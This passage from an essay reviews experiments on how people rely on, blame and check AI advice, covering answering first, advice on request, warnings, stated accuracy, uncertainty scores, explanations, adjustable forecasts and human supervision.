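People can feel responsible and still miss a partner's mistakes. The students who inspected circuit boards after the robot had checked them said they felt responsible for the task, about as strongly as those who worked alone. But they found fewer of the defects the robot had missed. Reminding people that they are responsible may therefore do little if their attention has already wandered.

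It is less clear whom people blame when they have followed bad advice. If people hold an adviser responsible only when it can answer for its actions, an AI should get less blame than a human adviser. Participants in the 2022 experiments by Rieger and colleagues thought a human expert took much more responsibility than an AI, which suggests that it does. But Tariq and colleagues found that people judged an algorithm's errors more harshly than a person's, which could mean they blame the AI more.

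Neither experiment settles the matter, because neither had participants divide the blame between an adviser and the person who took the advice. The die-rolling experiment by Leib and colleagues doesn't settle it either, because it didn't test whether anyone else would accept an AI's encouragement as an excuse for lying.

To test directly how people assign blame, researchers could describe the same bad advice and the same harm, attribute the advice to either an AI or a person, and ask people to divide 100 points of blame. The options would have to include the company that made or supplied the AI. Suppose people gave a human adviser 50 points and an AI only 20. If the 30-point difference went to the company, following an AI would be no worse for the user's reputation than following a colleague. If it went to the user, a cautious person would have good reason to prefer the colleague's advice,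 even if the AI's was just as accurate.

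## What brings trust into line with how good the helper is?

Most attempts to improve people's reliance on AI change how often they follow its advice, but few help them tell good advice from bad. For example, if someone disagrees with an AI 40 times, the AI might be right in 30 of those cases. If they follow it 60% of the time whether it is right or wrong, they get 18 answers right by taking good advice and 4 by rejecting bad advice, for a total of 22. If a warning lowers that rate to 40%, they accept bad advice in 4 cases instead of 6, but get only 18 answers right. If the AI were right in only 10 of the 40 cases, the same warning would raise their score from 18 to 22.

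A remedy for overreliance can do more harm than good when the AI is better than its users, because it can lead them to reject good advice. To find out whether a remedy helps, researchers have to count the good advice people reject as well as the bad advice they accept.

### Answering before seeing the advice

One way to stop people from copying a helper is to make them answer first. In the soldier experiments, students overrelied on the detector when they saw its verdict first and underrelied on it when they answered first. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested making people answer first, wait for advice or ask for it, and called such measures *cognitive forcing*. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in the 2021 study who answered first overrelied less than those who saw the AI's advice immediately with an explanation.

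Spillner and colleagues found the opposite in their own experiment. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. The AI's prediction was wrong for four students. Some participants saw the AI's prediction straight away, while others answered first, saw the prediction and then answered again. Answering first raised the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by more than half. It also seemed to raise agreement with the AI in general, though the increase could be due to chance, so there was no sign of more underreliance.

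Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had put time into a first answer were more open to a second opinion, but they didn't test this. The 2021 experiment may also have made answering first look better than it is, because the experiment compared it with explanations, which sometimes increase overreliance.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tried a variation in which advice appears only when people disagree with it. They asked 86 people whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. For some pairs, participants saw the AI's verdict beside the photographs. For others they answered first, and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. The percentages in the paper work out as follows:

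| Out of 1,000 pairs | Advice shown with the photographs | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, participant wrong | 56 | 40 |
| AI wrong, participant wrong | 21 | 28 |
| Participant right | 923 | 932 |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. People who saw the advice after a disagreement were reluctant to follow it. They kept 84% of their right answers when the advice was wrong, but also 41% of their wrong answers when the advice was right.

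However, these percentages leave out the pairs on which the participant and the AI made the same mistake. Those pairs account for 19 of the 28 errors in the second row. Participants saw no advice on them, so they had no prompt to look again. When all the pairs are included, delaying the advice led to fewer errors where the AI was right and more where it was wrong. The difference in total accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. The second row is also less certain than the first, because the AI was wrong about only three pairs per person in each part of the experiment.

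So answering first doesn't reliably reduce overreliance, and it's unlikely to when people tend to make the same mistakes as the AI. Neither of the 2026 experiments included a human adviser. In judge-advisor experiments with human advice, people also answer first and usually give the advice too little weight, so sticking to a first answer doesn't happen only with advice from machines.

### Advice on request

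People could also decide for themselves when they need help. In another experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 80 people judged 160 pairs of faces. For half of the pairs they saw the AI's verdict automatically, and for the other half they had to press a key to see it. They pressed it for only 26.5% of those pairs.

Participants followed the AI's verdict more when they asked for it than when it appeared automatically. When they didn't ask, they made fewer mistakes on pairs the AI had got wrong but more on pairs it had got right. These effects roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was about the same whether the verdict appeared automatically or only on request.

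This makes sense if people ask for advice when they are unsure. Someone who can't tell whether two photographs show the same man also has little basis for rejecting a wrong verdict. Advice on request therefore protects people from bad advice mainly when they feel confident, and then they may also miss good advice that would have corrected them.

### Warnings

A warning is easy to add, and many chatbots already display one. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments with a simulated medical task (*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 2026). Participants looked at images of dark and light cells and decided which colour was more common, which supposedly showed whether a patient had a disease. An invented AI recommended an answer for the first 60 images. It was wrong for ten of them, always those with one particular 60–40 mixture of colours.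 Participants then judged 25 more images without the AI.

The table shows how often they were wrong about the mixture that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions of the task.

| Experiment | What participants read about the AI | Errors with the AI | Errors after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
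| | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people) | Nothing about errors | 30% | 28% |
| | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 people) | Nothing about errors | 35% | 24% |
| | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| | Same warning, but no AI help | 4% | 6% |

The warnings seemed to work in the first two experiments, but in the third the same general warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Warned participants still made eight times as many of these errors as people who worked alone. But after the AI was switched off, the warned participants no longer differed significantly from people who had never used it, while the unwarned participants did.

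Vicente and Matute also conclude that it is better to state how often an AI is wrong than how often it is right. That conclusion is uncertain, because the group that read one statement did not differ significantly from the group that read the other. They cite earlier work by Kim and Song in which people were less likely to accept an AI's recommendations after reading either "20% error rate" or "80% accuracy" than after reading neither, and the wording made no difference.

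Warned participants made hardly any extra mistakes on images where the AI was right, but the warnings may still have made them rely on it too little. In the third experiment, people without an AI were wrong about at most 13% of any kind of image, so most participants could ignore good advice and still answer correctly.

Peters and Scharlau (2025) used harder tasks in *Interacting with fallible AI*, and their warning did not improve performance. In four small experiments, a total of 131 people either sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out or judged whether images were real or AI-generated. They did this once alone and again on another day with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, became much less accurate in the middle of the session, and then recovered.

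All participants read that the AI was very good but could make errors, and that they should use its advice. One group also read that they should stay cautious, that some of the AI's errors could be obvious to humans, and that their intuition was a useful guide to the other errors. With the AI's help, sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.85 in the group told to be cautious and by 0.89 in the group that was not.

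Right advice helped the cautious group slightly less than the other group, by 0.13. Wrong advice also harmed them less, but only by 0.07, which could be due to chance. Participants in both groups noticed when the advice got worse, and reported less trust and more distrust. But once the advice had recovered, they performed just as they had before.

The two sets of experiments differ in ways that may explain their results. Vicente and Matute's comparison groups read nothing about errors, whereas everyone in Peters and Scharlau's experiments learned that the AI could be wrong. Mentioning errors at all may help, while further emphasis adds little. A reminder to check is also more useful when checking is easy. People who look carefully can usually see which colour of cell is more common, but those who can't tell a real photograph from a generated one gain little from being told to look again.

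How often people see the warning may matter too. Peters and Scharlau describe one study in which a disclaimer shown before a chatbot conversation did not change people's attitudes to the chatbot's answers, and another in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced overreliance. None of these experiments tested a warning about a human adviser, so they can't show whether people take a warning about an AI more seriously than one about a colleague.

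### Stated accuracy

Telling people how accurate an AI is gives them more information than a general warning, but a wrong figure can mislead them. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which they told participants different accuracy rates for a face-matching AI whose true accuracy never changed. Participants followed the AI more when they read that it was highly accurate than when they read that it wasn't.

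A true accuracy figure can therefore bring people's overall reliance closer to the level the helper's accuracy justifies, as it did for the weaker systems in the lie-detection experiment. But it doesn't show which answers are wrong. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, participants who had read nothing about accuracy estimated afterwards that the AI was wrong 22% of the time. This was closer to the true rate of 17% than the estimates of either group that had been given a figure, yet the uninformed participants made the most errors. They followed the AI's wrong answers even on images where they could have seen the mistake.

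### Signs of uncertainty

If a system marked the answers it was unsure of, people could check those and accept the rest. Suppose a language model answers 100 questions, gets 20 wrong, and marks 25 answers as uncertain. If 15 of the marked answers are wrong, a user who checks only those marked will find three quarters of the mistakes. If the model marks answers at random, the user will find only about five mistakes. About one in five of the unmarked answers will then still be wrong, but the user may trust them more because they are unmarked.

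Kokje and colleagues tested a similar approach with 77 people. Their AI gave a verdict on every pair of faces, and for some pairs it also showed a similarity score. It classified pairs scoring above 60% as the same person, so a score of 62% meant a close call. The score didn't improve participants' accuracy, whether it appeared automatically or on request. Earlier experiments with similarity scores had found no reduction in overreliance.

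When the score was available on request, participants asked for it more often if the AI's verdict was wrong (19.9% of pairs) than if it was right (12.0%). This suggests they had some sense of which verdicts were doubtful. But those who asked were more likely to reject the verdict even when it was right, so their suspicion did not make them more accurate overall.

Participants also had to work out for themselves that a score near 60% meant uncertainty. A language model can put its doubt into words, as a person does, which should be easier to understand. But Spillner and colleagues note that in research on simpler systems, information about an AI's confidence has helped people in some studies and increased overreliance in others.

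The film questions that Marcoccia and colleagues used would be good for testing how people respond to uncertain answers. If the model's answer about the colour of the turtle had included some doubt, more people might have admitted that they didn't know. Attributing the same uncertain answers to a person would show whether people respond to them differently when they come from an AI.

### Explanations and feedback

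People may forgive a helper's mistakes if they know what causes them. In the studies with the soldier slides in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003), students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Students who had learned why the aid might make errors trusted and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

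This kind of explanation reduces underreliance on a good aid but increases overreliance on a poor one. To help people tell the aid's right answers from its wrong ones, the explanation would also have to give them something to check. For example, people who know that the aid mistakes shadows for soldiers can look for shadows, although they have little time to do so when the slide disappears after three quarters of a second.

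Explanations of individual answers have the same limitation. In the university experiment by Spillner and colleagues, some participants saw which three facts about a student best fitted the AI's prediction. Seeing these facts had no significant effect on how often they accepted wrong predictions. The researchers chose facts that supported whatever the AI predicted, so wrong predictions also came with reasons in their favour. Real explanations may be more revealing, but Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

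Feedback on results lets people judge a helper by its record. Kokje and colleagues describe a face-matching experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which participants learned after each pair whether they had been right. Participants relied on the AI more after it had repeatedly been correct, which is appropriate for a helper with a good record. But people can also react too strongly to the errors they see, as the students who lost trust in reliable aids did.

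### Letting people change the answer

Some people reject an algorithm because using it means giving up any say in the result. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that a small amount of control makes them much more willing to use one. In the first experiment, 288 people forecast the percentile scores of 20 real American school pupils on a mathematics test, and earned a larger bonus for more accurate forecasts. They could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

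Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule the model for 10 of the 20 pupils. Both groups with some control made more accurate forecasts than the group with none. People who chose the model and could adjust it moved its forecasts by less than 5 of the allowed 10 percentiles on average.

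The amount of control hardly mattered. An early draft of the paper reports a larger experiment with the same task, in which 47% chose a model they couldn't change. The share rose to 71% when they could adjust it by either 10 or 5 percentiles, and to 68% when they could adjust it by only 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can't do much to correct a model that is typically off by 17.5, so these participants probably wanted some part in the forecast more than to fix its mistakes.

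Letting people adjust a model's forecasts reduces underreliance, and a tight limit on adjustments also restricts how much people can worsen a good forecast. In one experiment, people forecast how states ranked by number of airline passengers. The model's forecasts were off by 4.3 places on average, and people who could adjust them by up to 5 places moved them by an average of 1.83. Even if every adjustment had been in the wrong direction, their average error would have been only about 6.1 places, compared with 7.7 for people who turned down a model they couldn't adjust and made their own forecasts.

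But people can become more willing to use an algorithm without making better forecasts. In the airline experiment, 77% chose the model when they could overrule its forecasts for 10 of 20 states, compared with 47% when they couldn't change them. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate. Some of those who chose the model made large changes to its forecasts, and those who turned it down forecast especially badly.

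Letting people adjust a model's forecasts would not protect them from a bad model either. Participants in these experiments chose whether to use the model before seeing any of its forecasts, based on its stated average error and a description of it as sophisticated. The model was worth using because it was better than most people. If it had been worse, the chance to adjust its forecasts by 2 percentiles might have attracted just as many people and left them with nearly all of its errors. The aim should therefore be to raise acceptance of helpers that are better than the people they help, and to lower it for the others.

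This is also the only remedy here that researchers have tried directly on human advice. In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered people forecasts from an earlier participant with no special expertise. They, too, were more willing to use the forecasts when they could modify them. People therefore want some control over human advice as well as machine advice, and this seems to apply to any helper they expect to make mistakes.

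### Having a person check the AI

The European Union's AI Act requires human supervision of AI in high-risk uses such as healthcare, partly so that someone will catch its mistakes. People don't always find this supervision reassuring. In experiments by Longoni and colleagues, a doctor's involvement overcame people's reluctance to use AI, but in experiments by Reis and colleagues, it did not raise ratings of a chatbot's medical advice.

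How much a person's check should reassure us depends on how many of the AI's mistakes they catch and how many new ones they add. In the face-matching experiment, the AI made 75 mistakes per 1,000 pairs. When people saw its verdict only after a disagreement, they avoided 47 of those mistakes but got 40 pairs wrong that the AI had got right, a net gain of seven right answers. When the verdict appeared with the photographs, people avoided 54 mistakes but added 56, so they did slightly worse than the AI alone. In the university experiment, the participants and the AI were both right 73% of the time.

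These participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task, and a doctor with time to read a chatbot's answer may catch more errors. But working with an AI can also make someone worse at checking its answers. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, participants who had not been warned kept making the AI's particular mistake after the AI was switched off. People who have picked up an AI's errors are less likely to notice them.

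It may be better for the person and the AI to judge separately, and then to combine their judgements by calculation. Kokje and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues in which a specialist in comparing faces and an algorithm each rated how similar the faces were. Combining their ratings gave perfect accuracy, which neither achieved alone. This way, nobody has to decide whether to trust the AI in a particular case, and the person's judgement stays independent of the AI's. Two people's ratings can be combined in the same way. But the method needs judgements that can be expressed as numbers, so it is of little use to someone deciding whether to accept a job in another city.
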